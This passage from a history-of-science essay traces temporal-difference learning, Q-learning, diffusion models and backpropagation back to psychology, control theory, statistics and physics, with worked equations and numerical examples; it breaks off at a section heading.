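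The rule shares the reward, the current prediction and the correction by a small fraction of the error with Rescorla and Wagner's rule, and adds only γ*V*(*s′*). If γ is 0, it reduces to theirs, except that it applies to moments instead of trials. The new term also matches Bellman's equation. If we replace the equation's average over all possible next states with the value of the state that actually occurred, the expression inside the brackets becomes *r* + γ*V*(*s′*). The program does not need to know the probabilities of the next states, because likely ones turn up more often in its experience.

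But Sutton did not get the term by reading Bellman. Barto writes that the connection to dynamic programming surprised him more than any other they came across.

### From conditioning to a general method

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used temporal-difference predictions to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program received a training signal only when it failed, because the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. One part of the program, the *critic*, learned to predict failure. Another part, the *actor*, chose which way to push and treated any drop in the predicted risk of failure as an immediate reward, so it could learn before the pole fell.

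Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, took the prediction method out of the controller and studied it alone. He thought people had understood it poorly because they had only used it inside larger systems. His main example is weather forecasting, with no rewards, animals or actions. A forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. With the usual method, the forecaster waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the actual weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in.

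The two methods are closely related, because the final error is the sum of the changes along the way:

*z* − *P<sub>t</sub>* = (*P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *P<sub>t</sub>*) + (*P*<sub>*t*+2</sub> − *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) + … + (*z* − *P<sub>m</sub>*),

where *z* is the outcome, *P<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction at time *t* and *P<sub>m</sub>* is the last prediction. If it does rain, Monday's forecast was 50 points too low, and 25 of those points had already appeared by Tuesday. Sutton proved that for predictions that are weighted sums of the observations, a program that corrects all its earlier forecasts after each change ends up with exactly the weights that Widrow and Hoff's rule would give, while storing much less. He then generalized the method by shrinking the correction by a factor λ for each step back in time. At λ = 1 it reproduces the older rule. For any smaller λ it produces changes that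 no ordinary error-correcting method makes, and at λ = 0 it corrects only the latest prediction, as in the worked update above. He also proved that the method converges to the right predictions in some special cases.

### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins combined this work with Bellman's. In *Turing Award 2025* (Watkins), he recalls leaving Cambridge without a doctorate after failing to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. In 1987 his employer, Philips, sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. During a talk, he asked the speaker whether he had worked on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done, but Watkins realized that it had not. Sutton, who had liked the question, gave him some papers in the coffee break, including the one on pole balancing.

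Watkins read that paper repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but it seemed unrelated to any other theory. He found the framework he wanted in the company library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, but the book assumed that all the probabilities were known. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside a Markov decision process and had to find its way around one state at a time.

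His answer was *Q-learning*, which he presented in his 1989 thesis. The program keeps a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state, and after each step it changes that value by

Δ*Q*(*s*, *a*) = α[*r* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The maximum over the next actions *a′* comes from Bellman's equation, and the correction by a fraction of the error comes from the learning rules. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, noticed that Watkins's proof of convergence was too weak, and he and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992.

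Once the link to control theory was clear, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to the American Control Conference as a computationally simple way to control nonlinear systems whose behavior is not known in advance. They used Q-learning as their example. A year later Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, which combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network, played backgammon at close to the level of the best human players. It needed more than a million games against itself, but this was fast compared with dynamic programming, which would take 1,000 years for one pass.

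### How much came from psychology

Barto, Sutton and Watkins certainly knew the psychology, but it is less clear what they took from it. Gershman, the cognitive scientist who doubts that AI learned much from the brain, points out that Sutton and Barto published one model of conditioning in 1981 and a better one, based on the temporal-difference error, in 1990, though they had largely the same animal data both times. In his account, they arrived at the algorithm only after they had clarified the engineering problem.

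The order of events supports him. Sutton first developed the algorithm for the pole-balancing controller and in his 1984 dissertation, and he and Barto revised their model of conditioning to match it only afterward. When Sutton (1989) announced the 1990 chapter online, he presented it as connecting animal conditioning to a method the pole balancer already used. By comparison, economists applied psychologists' mathematical theories of learning to economic models from 1973, partly to simulate more realistic people, but their work did not lead to temporal-difference learning.

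The best reply to Gershman is that the problem itself came from psychology. AI researchers had largely stopped working on learning from reward, and Barto and Sutton took it up because a physiologist with a theory about pleasure-seeking neurons persuaded them that it mattered. Gershman's comparison is also about data, but Sutton drew on theories. The rules Sutton described in 1978 and the 1981 model already compared successive predictions, years before he had the final algorithm. I therefore don't think the unchanged data show that psychology contributed nothing to the solution.

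It is easier than usual to judge whether the method would have appeared without psychology, because parts of it did. Samuel had compared successive evaluations in 1959. In 1981, while finishing their controller, Barto and Sutton found a 1977 paper by Ian Witten with essentially the λ = 0 rule for an adaptive controller. People with other starting points could evidently find the rule, although Witten's work built on earlier trial-and-error machines and so was not wholly separate from psychology. Klopf's hypothesis provided a reason to spend years on a problem that most of the field had dropped.

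Watkins had an algorithm and went looking for a theory to support it. A language model that has read about dynamic programming could probably connect it to his algorithm quickly. An automated research system would find it harder to reproduce Barto and Sutton's decision if its scorer rewarded quick gains, since about 15 years passed between the start of the Amherst project and TD-Gammon.

### The dopamine findings

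Reinforcement learning influenced research on the brain's dopamine system, though people sometimes cite that system as a source of reinforcement learning. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's handling of reward. The neurons fired in bursts when an animal received a reward it did not expect. As the animal learned that a cue came before the reward, the neurons began to fire in bursts at the cue, and their response to the reward faded.

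The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. Suppose a cue comes before a reward of 1, with no discounting. Before learning, all values are 0, so the error when the reward arrives is 1. After learning, the cue has a value of 1. Its unexpected appearance produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the reward that follows produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague described this match in 1997. Dayan had earlier repaired Watkins's proof, so the idea reached neuroscience partly through someone who had worked on the algorithm.

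Barto stresses that he and his colleagues developed the algorithms without knowing how dopamine neurons behave. He writes that neuroscientists now almost universally accept that bursts of activity in these neurons signal errors in predicting reward, and more cautiously that these might be temporal-difference errors. The findings are good evidence that the algorithm captures something real about learning, but they cannot show where it came from.

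### What language models still use

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models. ACM notes that the second phase of ChatGPT's training used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* links the prize-winning work to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a typical setup, the model attempts a math problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then applies the law of effect to text by making the successful attempts more likely.

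The usual algorithms are *policy gradients*, which adjust the weights directly to make rewarded outputs more likely. Ronald Williams, a coauthor of the 1991 conference paper, published the basic version in 1992. Some systems add a critic that predicts the reward partway through an answer, as the pole balancer did. Proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 and later used to train models on human feedback, uses such a critic.

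Other systems do without the critic. In group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the program compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem. If three of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.375. In the simplest version, each correct attempt then counts for 0.625 and each wrong one for −0.375. These values are reward minus expected reward, the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner error. The method treats the whole answer as a single step, so it drops the term that links one state's value to the next. Companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so it is hard to know how many still use a critic. But all of these methods learn from a grade instead of a right answer, which is the oldest of the borrowed ideas.

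### The origin of each part

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| The problem of learning from reward | Loose inspiration from psychology |
| Correcting a prediction by a fraction of its error | Independent rediscovery in engineering and psychology |
| Learning from the next prediction | Home-grown in Samuel's program; loose inspiration from psychology in Sutton's work |
| Markov decision processes and Bellman's equation | Direct import from control theory |
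| Q-learning | Direct import of dynamic programming, with a home-grown change that removes the need to know the probabilities |
| Policy gradients | Home-grown |

Bellman's equation is the clearest direct import, but its distance from machine learning is debatable. Bellman worked in both control theory and operations research, and dynamic programming is an optimization method. The equation could be classed as a far-field import based on the engineers who used it, or as a near-field one based on its mathematics.

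## Diffusion models: nonequilibrium thermodynamics and statistics

Diffusion models are a standard example of machine learning borrowing from physics, because the 2015 paper that introduced them has thermodynamics in its title. They also provide unusually good evidence on whether the idea from physics was necessary, since four years later a researcher who had started from statistics arrived at nearly the same method, apparently without having heard of the first one.

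### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model produces new examples, usually images, that resemble its training data. During training, the program repeatedly adds a little random noise to every pixel of a real image until nothing recognizable remains. A neural network learns to undo these steps. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

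Each noise-adding step changes a pixel's value *x* as follows:

*x<sub>t</sub>* = √(1 − β<sub>*t*</sub>) *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + √β<sub>*t*</sub> *z<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is a fresh random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and β<sub>*t*</sub> is the variance of the noise that step *t* adds. The first square root shrinks the old value slightly. If the pixel values start with a variance of 1, they keep it, because (1 − β<sub>*t*</sub>) + β<sub>*t*</sub> = 1.

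Sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, so the program can jump straight to any step:

*x<sub>t</sub>* = √*a<sub>t</sub>* *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a<sub>t</sub>*) ε, where *a<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)(1 − β<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − β<sub>*t*</sub>).

In this formula, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original value and ε is a single Gaussian draw. If β is 0.02 at every step, then after 100 steps *a* is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.133. The original value is multiplied by √0.133, or about 0.36, and the noise has a variance of 1 − 0.133, or about 0.87.

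Going backward is harder because many different images could have produced the same noisy one. To determine which is most likely, the network has to learn from examples what real images look like. Adding only a little noise at each step makes this manageable, because the possible earlier values then also form a Gaussian and the network mainly has to find its center.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its best-known form. Their program picks a training image, a step number and some noise at random, makes the noisy image with the shortcut formula, and trains the network to predict the noise. To generate an image, it repeats the step

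*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> = [*x<sub>t</sub>* − β<sub>*t*</sub> ε̂ / √(1 − *a<sub>t</sub>*)] / √(1 − β<sub>*t*</sub>) + σ<sub>*t*</sub> *z*,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction, *z* is a fresh Gaussian draw and σ<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much new noise goes in. In the example above, suppose the noise draw for one pixel was 0.5. Noise then makes up √0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.47, of the pixel's value after 100 steps. Even if the network predicts 0.5 exactly, the first backward step removes only 0.02 × 0.5 / √0.87, or about 0.01. Ho and his coauthors used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves about 0.6% of the original scale at the end.

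### The route from thermodynamics

Nonequilibrium thermodynamics is the physics of systems that have not settled into balance, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. The ink starts in a complicated shape and ends up evenly spread, a state that a simple formula can describe. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had a side interest in the subject while working on generative models as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford.

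*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) addresses an old problem in statistics. A flexible model can give every possible image a positive number, higher for more realistic images. Turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over all possible images, called the *normalizing constant* *Z*. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the sum has 256<sup>3,072</sup> terms. Simple models avoid this sum but cannot describe photographs.

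Physicists face the same kind of sum when they calculate a system's free energy, which is the energy available to do work. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski showed how to find the difference in free energy between two states, Δ*F*, by driving a system from one to the other many times and measuring the work *W* that each run takes:

average of *e*<sup>−*W*/*kT*</sup> = *e*<sup>−Δ*F*/*kT*</sup>,

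where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The equation holds even if every run is fast and wasteful. Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in a statistics journal in 2001, uses the same identity to estimate the ratio of two normalizing constants. It does so by gradually changing one probability distribution into another.

Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors cited both works and treated them as one idea under two names. They used it to write the probability of an image as an average over many runs of the noise-adding process:

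*p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) = average of *p*(*x<sub>T</sub>*) ∏<sub>*t*</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *x<sub>t</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Here *T* is the number of steps, *q* is the probability of a noise-adding step, and *p* is the probability of the learned step back. Every factor is a simple distribution, so there is no need to compute *Z*. If the steps are so small that the reversal is exact, every run gives the same answer, so one run is enough. Physicists call such a process quasi-static.

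Another borrowed result explains why the backward steps can be Gaussian. In 1949 the mathematician William Feller showed that for many diffusion processes, the reverse process has the same form as the forward one. He published this in the proceedings of a symposium on statistics and probability, so machine learning researchers could have found it without going through physics.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote that they had worked from "ideas from physics, quasi-static processes, and annealed importance sampling" and not from variational Bayesian methods, a family of techniques that statisticians and machine learning researchers use to approximate difficult probabilities. This is accurate as history, but their mathematics overlaps with those methods. They could not train on the average directly, so they trained on a lower bound for it, and they noted that the derivation of this bound parallels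 the one in variational Bayesian methods. Other machine learning researchers had published similar bounds in 2013 and 2014. In 2020, Ho and his coauthors presented diffusion models as an application of variational inference and mentioned thermodynamics only in their abstract, as an inspiration.

The 2015 program used one further idea from physics, which Ho's team later dropped. In thermodynamics, the speed of a process at each stage determines how much free energy it wastes, so the program learned how much noise to add at each step. Ho's team instead used a fixed schedule, which, according to a footnote in the 2015 paper, seemed to work just as well.

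The first diffusion model had respectable results on the measure used at the time, the probability a model gave to images it had not seen. On handwritten digits, it scored 317 bits, compared with 309 for an earlier method and 325 for a generative adversarial network (GAN), then a new design in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. On artificial images of overlapping circles, it scored 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous record of 1.244. It did less well on photographs. Sohl-Dickstein remembered squinting at an early output and thinking, "that colored blob looks like a truck". He was thrilled, but the images looked worse than those from GANs and took much longer to make. He told Quanta Magazine that he did not think others found the work exciting.

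### The route from statistics

The other route avoids *Z* with a piece of calculus. The logarithm of a probability is the logarithm of the model's number for that image minus log *Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every image, it disappears when one takes the derivative with respect to the pixels. Statisticians call this derivative the *score*, which has nothing to do with test scores:

*s*(*x*) = ∇<sub>*x*</sub> log *p*(*x*).

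The score gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proved that a program can fit a model's score to data without knowing the true score. The subject was statistics, but Hyvärinen worked in a computer science department and published in a machine learning journal.

Hyvärinen's formula was too slow for large networks and large images. In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a version that needed less computation, using denoising autoencoders. The program adds noise of standard deviation σ to a clean value *x* to get *x̃*, then trains the network to output −(*x̃* − *x*)/σ<sup>2</sup>. If the clean value is 1, σ is 0.5 and the noisy value is 1.3, the target is −0.3/0.25 = −1.2, which points back toward the clean value. The network receives only the noisy value, so its best output is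 the average target over all the clean values that might have produced it. That average is exactly the score of the noisy data, so a network that learns to remove noise also learns the score.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, turned this into an image generator. They started from random values and repeatedly applied

*x* ← *x* + (η/2) *s*(*x*) + √η *z*,

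where η is a small step size and *z* is fresh Gaussian noise. This procedure, *Langevin dynamics*, moves the image toward higher probability while random jolts keep it from always ending in the same place.

The simple version fails on photographs. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a random starting point is almost certainly far from all of them, where the network had no training examples. Langevin dynamics also gets proportions wrong, even with perfect scores, as Song and Ermon found when they tested it on two separate clusters, one with a fifth of the probability and the other with four fifths. Near either cluster, the score does not depend on the cluster's share, because multiplying a probability by a constant does not change the derivative of its logarithm.

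Adding noise to the data fills the empty regions, but it also distorts the images. In a blog post also titled *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song describes the solution as using several amounts of noise at once. He and Ermon trained one network on ten noise levels, from a standard deviation of 1 down to 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. To generate an image, they ran 100 Langevin steps at the highest level, then started the next level from the result, and so on down to the lowest. With only the lowest level, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

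The usual measure of image quality by then was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features from an image-recognition network, with lower scores being better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32, close to the 21.7 of a good GAN. It also set a record on another quality measure, the Inception score, among models that did not use class labels. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) thought the potential impact of such a method was "very large".

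Song told Quanta Magazine that he had not known about diffusion models. After the 2019 paper came out, Sohl-Dickstein emailed to tell him about the connection. Song was a doctoral student at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had done the earlier work, so the 2015 paper cannot have been well known even there. Song's recollection is the main evidence that the 2019 work was independent. An October 2020 revision of the 2019 paper does discuss the earlier method and criticizes it as hard to scale.

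### How the routes joined

Jonathan Ho saw that the two methods were nearly the same. The network in the 2015 method predicted the center of each backward Gaussian, but if it predicts the noise instead, the lower bound becomes a weighted sum of squared errors, with one term for each noise level. Apart from the weights, this is Vincent's objective, and the generating step resembles Langevin dynamics. Ho and his colleagues considered this equivalence one of their main contributions.

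Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, made the connection exact by letting the number of noise levels go to infinity. The noise-adding process then becomes a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous random change:

d*x* = *f*(*x*, *t*) d*t* + *g*(*t*) d*w*,

where *f* is a steady drift, d*w* is an instant of random noise and *g* is its strength. In Ho's version the drift is −½β(*t*)*x*, because √(1 − β) is approximately 1 − β/2 when β is small. In Song and Ermon's version there is no drift, and the noise simply accumulates.

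In 1982 the control theorist Brian Anderson had published the equation for running such a process backward:

d*x* = [*f*(*x*, *t*) − *g*(*t*)<sup>2</sup> ∇<sub>*x*</sub> log *p<sub>t</sub>*(*x*)] d*t* + *g*(*t*) d*w̄*,

where d*t* is now a step backward in time and d*w̄* is again random noise. The researchers choose *f* and *g* themselves, so the only unknown is the score of the noisy data. Both routes had been training networks to estimate it. Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears* reports that the simplicity of this equation surprised Song and his coauthors, so they may not have started from Anderson's paper.

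### What closed the gap

In 2020 Ho's team reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, better than the 3.26 of the best GAN without class labels in their comparison. The original 2015 model has no matching figure because the FID did not exist yet. The two models can be compared in bits per color value, where fewer is better. The 2020 model needed at most 3.75, against 5.40 for the 2015 model.

The noise-adding formula had not changed at all in those five years, and both teams used 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10. Ho's team tested some of what had changed by training the same network in different ways:

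| What the network predicts | Training objective | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Center of the backward step | Full bound, learned variance | 23.69 |
| Center of the backward step | Full bound, fixed variance | 13.22 |
| Noise | Full bound, fixed variance | 13.51 |
| Noise | Squared error, all steps weighted equally | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise made no difference by itself. The large gain came from combining noise prediction with equal weights for all steps, while predicting the center with a similarly simplified objective made training unstable. The full bound gives heavy weight to the steps with the least noise. With Ho's schedule, and with the variance of the fresh noise set to β<sub>*t*</sub>, it weights the second step about 27 times as heavily as the last. These low-noise steps involve details that people can barely see, so equal weighting shifts training toward the harder task of recovering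 shapes from heavy noise.

The same change made the model slightly worse by the older measure, which rose from 3.70 to 3.75 bits. A researcher who cared only about probabilities would have rejected it, as would an automated research system that used that measure. But Ho told Quanta Magazine that to get people's attention, "I needed to make the model generate great-looking samples".

The network had improved too. Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors had used a fairly simple convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. Ho's team used a U-Net, which researchers had introduced in 2015 for segmenting biomedical images. It shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, passing details from the first half of the network to the second. The team added self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, and encoded the step number with a method from the Transformer, a 2017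 design for language. They also used group normalization, from 2018, and dropout, which improved the CIFAR-10 images. Most of these parts did not exist when Sohl-Dickstein's paper first appeared in March 2015.

Nobody seems to have trained the 2015 network with the 2020 objective, so it is hard to say how much the network and the objective each contributed. The other route offers a useful comparison. Song and colleagues lowered the FID of Song and Ermon's approach from 25.32 to 2.20, better than Ho's result, by using better networks, better ways of generating images and continuous noise levels. Alternating backward steps with Langevin steps, one of their changes to the generating procedure, cut the FID of one model from 4.79 to 3.60 but doubled the computation.

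The five-year delay between importing the idea from physics and succeeding with it therefore had at least two causes. The physics framework worked, but generating good images also required components that machine learning researchers developed later for other purposes. Few people were working on diffusion models in the meantime, because the early images were not very promising.

### The origin of each part

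| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Turning data into noise through many small steps | Direct import from physics in 2015; home-grown in 2019, with loose inspiration from annealing methods |
| Averaging over runs of the forward process | Direct import, from physics (Jarzynski) or statistics (annealed importance sampling) |
| Form of the reverse process | Shared tool from probability theory (Feller); direct import from control theory (Anderson) |
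| Score matching | Direct import from statistics, a near field |
| Learning the score by removing noise | Home-grown |
| Langevin dynamics | Direct import from physics, long before 2019 |
| Noise prediction, equal weighting and the network | Home-grown |

The method as a whole counts as a far-field import if its origin is the 2015 paper, which took over a worked-out framework and named its source. Someone who began the history with Song and Ermon would more likely call diffusion models a near-field import from statistics, with improvements made within machine learning.

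### Was thermodynamics necessary?

Song and Ermon's work is strong evidence that a good image generator did not depend on the 2015 paper. They had a different starting point, their images were already competitive, and machine learning researchers are good at fixing the kind of weaknesses that remained. The later FID of 2.20 also supports this, but it is less independent evidence because by then Song could learn from Ho's model and had Sohl-Dickstein as a coauthor.

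The second route still depended on ideas from physics. Paul Langevin devised his equation in 1908 to describe a particle jostled by a fluid, and the physicist Giorgio Parisi applied it to computer simulation in 1981. Song and Ermon credited the idea of lowering the noise gradually to simulated annealing, a 1983 optimization method modeled on the slow cooling of a solid, and to annealed importance sampling. Sohl-Dickstein's team had also used annealed importance sampling, so the two routes share a source. But by 2019 these were ordinary tools of statistics and computer science that someone could use without reading any physics, so the second route needed no new import from a distant field.

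The 2015 thermodynamic framework contributed three features that Song and Ermon's first model lacked. Ho's team thought that these, along with a different network, had improved their images. The signal shrinks at each step, the process ends in nearly pure noise, and the coefficients of the generating formula follow from the noise schedule instead of being set by hand. Song's group soon did better without the shrinking, so the framework probably brought good results forward by a year or two at most. The thermodynamic route had itself attracted little interest until Ho improved it with ideas from the statistical one.

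### Diffusion and flow matching in 2026

Quanta Magazine (2025) called diffusion models the backbone of image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) also lists video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasting among their uses. The 2015 formula for adding noise is still standard, and it appears unchanged in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey of methods for filling in missing parts of medical scans, and in *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026).

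Some newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 from 2024, use *flow matching*, which several groups introduced in 2022. In its simplest form, it mixes noise ε and an image *x*<sub>0</sub> along a straight line, *x<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *t*)ε + *t* *x*<sub>0</sub>, with *t* running from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction from noise to image, *x*<sub>0</sub> − ε. By the first formula, this direction equals (*x<sub>t</sub>* − ε)/*t*, so a network that can predict the noise can also predict the direction. Flow matching is thus closely related to diffusion, and its derivation does not use thermodynamics. Diffusion models were already famous when it appeared, so it is not a third independent route.

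## Neural networks: neuroscience, control theory and statistical physics

Diffusion models and most modern reinforcement learning programs use neural networks, whose basic unit came from a theory of nerve cells. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that turns on when its inputs pass a threshold. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network of such switches that could learn from examples. Few people dispute that neuroscience loosely inspired this work.

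The perceptron could train only one layer of weights. The origins of the methods that went beyond this limit are more contested. People trace backpropagation, which trains nearly all networks today, to control theory. They trace convolutional networks to studies of the cat's brain, and Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines to the physics of magnets.

### Passing errors backward

To train a network, a program needs the *gradient* for each weight, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. It could change one weight at a time and measure the error, but a network with a million weights would then need a million extra runs for every example. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky experimented with a machine of this kind. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, it estimated the gradient for only one weight per cycle and never learned well.

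*Backpropagation* finds all the gradients in a single pass from the output back to the input. Each layer of the network computes

*z*(*k*+1) = σ(*W*(*k*) *z*(*k*)),

where *z*(*k*) is the list of numbers in layer *k*, *W*(*k*) is the table of weights leading to the next layer, and σ is a smooth function that acts on each number separately. The *sensitivity* λ(*k*) records how much the error would change if each number in layer *k* changed slightly. For the last layer, it follows directly from comparing the output with the right answer. For earlier layers,

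λ(*k*) = *W*(*k*)<sup>T</sup> [σ′ · λ(*k*+1)],

where σ′ is the slope of σ at each unit of the next layer. The superscript T means that the weights now carry numbers in the opposite direction, so each unit adds up the sensitivities of all the units it feeds.

In a chain with one unit in each of three layers, and with σ left out for simplicity, an input of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 3 give the middle unit a value of 1 and the output a value of 3. If the right answer is 2 and the error is half the squared difference, the output's sensitivity is 3 − 2 = 1. The middle unit acts on the output through a weight of 3, so its sensitivity is 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient for a weight is the sensitivity of the unit after it times the value of the unit before it, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the second weight and 3 × 2 = 6 for the first. Raising the first weight by 0.01 increases the error by about 0.06, which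 matches its gradient of 6.

### The adjoint equation

Around 1960, control engineers wanted to know how to adjust a rocket's thrust at each moment so that the rocket would end up in the right place. Changing the thrust at one moment affects the rocket's position and speed for the rest of the flight. The engineers worked backward from the end of the flight, calculating sensitivities that they called adjoint variables or costates.

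| | Neural network | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Forward step | *z*(*k*+1) = σ(*W*(*k*) *z*(*k*)) | *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *u<sub>t</sub>*) |
| Adjustable quantity | Weights *W*(*k*) | Thrust *u<sub>t</sub>* |
| Quantity to reduce | Error in the output | Distance from the target |
| Backward step | λ(*k*) = *W*(*k*)<sup>T</sup> [σ′ · λ(*k*+1)] | λ<sub>*t*</sub> = (∂*f*/∂*x<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> |

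Backpropagation and the method of adjoints from control theory use the same formula for their backward steps, because the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the slope σ′ of the activation function times the weights. Henry Kelley published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published one for processes with several stages in 1961. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, traces the method of adjoints to Bryson's paper and calls it equivalent to backpropagation.

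The match also holds in continuous time, but it depends on how the continuous adjoint equation is discretized. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious discretization does not give backpropagation, while a slightly different one does.

The control version also explains why the early layers of deep networks had tiny gradients. Recht notes that in a stable system, early inputs have little effect on the final state, so their gradients are tiny. In deep networks, the S-shaped function that researchers used for σ in the 1980s has a slope of at most 0.25, so with weights near 1, ten layers shrink a sensitivity to about a millionth of its size.

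### Who learned it from whom

Most of the historical record suggests that neural network researchers did not take backpropagation from Bryson or Kelley, so it was probably not a direct import from their distant field.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general computation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, while studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He told Griewank that the idea came to him one afternoon in a Copenhagen park (*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, 2012). The thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks, and Liu found that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

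Paul Werbos came closest to bringing the adjoint method from control theory to neural networks. He took decision and control as a minor subject at Harvard, and his thesis committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had covered the adjoint method in a control textbook written with Bryson. Yet Werbos said that he reached backpropagation by trying to turn Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy into equations. He recalled that Ho doubted it would work. His 1974 thesis cited related work in control, but he later wrote that he found it easier to prove his result directly than to derive it from that work. The thesis used backpropagation to forecast nationalism because his committee would not accept neural networks as a topic.

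David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. He wanted to extend Widrow and Hoff's error-correcting rule from a single layer to several. He treated each smooth unit as linear near its current value, worked out the corrections, and only afterward recognized the result as gradient descent. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986. Rumelhart said he had not known of Werbos or the control literature, and counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), his group learned of David Parker's version only after finding its own. Parker drew attention to Werbos's work.

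These accounts rest on the memories of people with reputations at stake, but they fit the separate starting points, which were flight paths, rounding errors, Freud and a learning rule. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, perhaps "one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature". Stuart Dreyfus, who had derived the control formulas from the chain rule alone in 1962, might have claimed to have influenced neural network researchers, but in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990) he wrote that they had "rediscovered" the formulas.

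Machine learning researchers therefore rediscovered backpropagation independently, using the chain rule, a tool they shared with control engineers. They developed the method without help, but only some twenty years after control engineers had published it. A language model that had read both literatures might have made the connection in the 1960s.

Noticing the match might not have been enough, because the picture of the neuron borrowed from neuroscience held the field back. Early researchers built their networks from on-off switches because McCulloch and Pitts had described nerve cells that way. A switch has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the backward pass returns nothing useful. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two layers of such units, recalled that his group would have "given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". By Werbos's account,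 when he proposed smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons sent ones and zeros, and that no one would believe two outsiders who told biologists otherwise.

Hinton also resisted, telling Rumelhart that the method would get stuck in solutions that were only locally best, and went on working on Boltzmann machines. Terrence Sejnowski tried both and quickly found backpropagation about ten times faster. When Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year, he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. Everyone refused, partly because real neurons do not send each other decimal numbers, so he wrote it himself in a weekend. An automated research system that ran both methods and kept the faster one would have avoided this delay, provided someone had included smooth units among its options.

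### The dispute over credit

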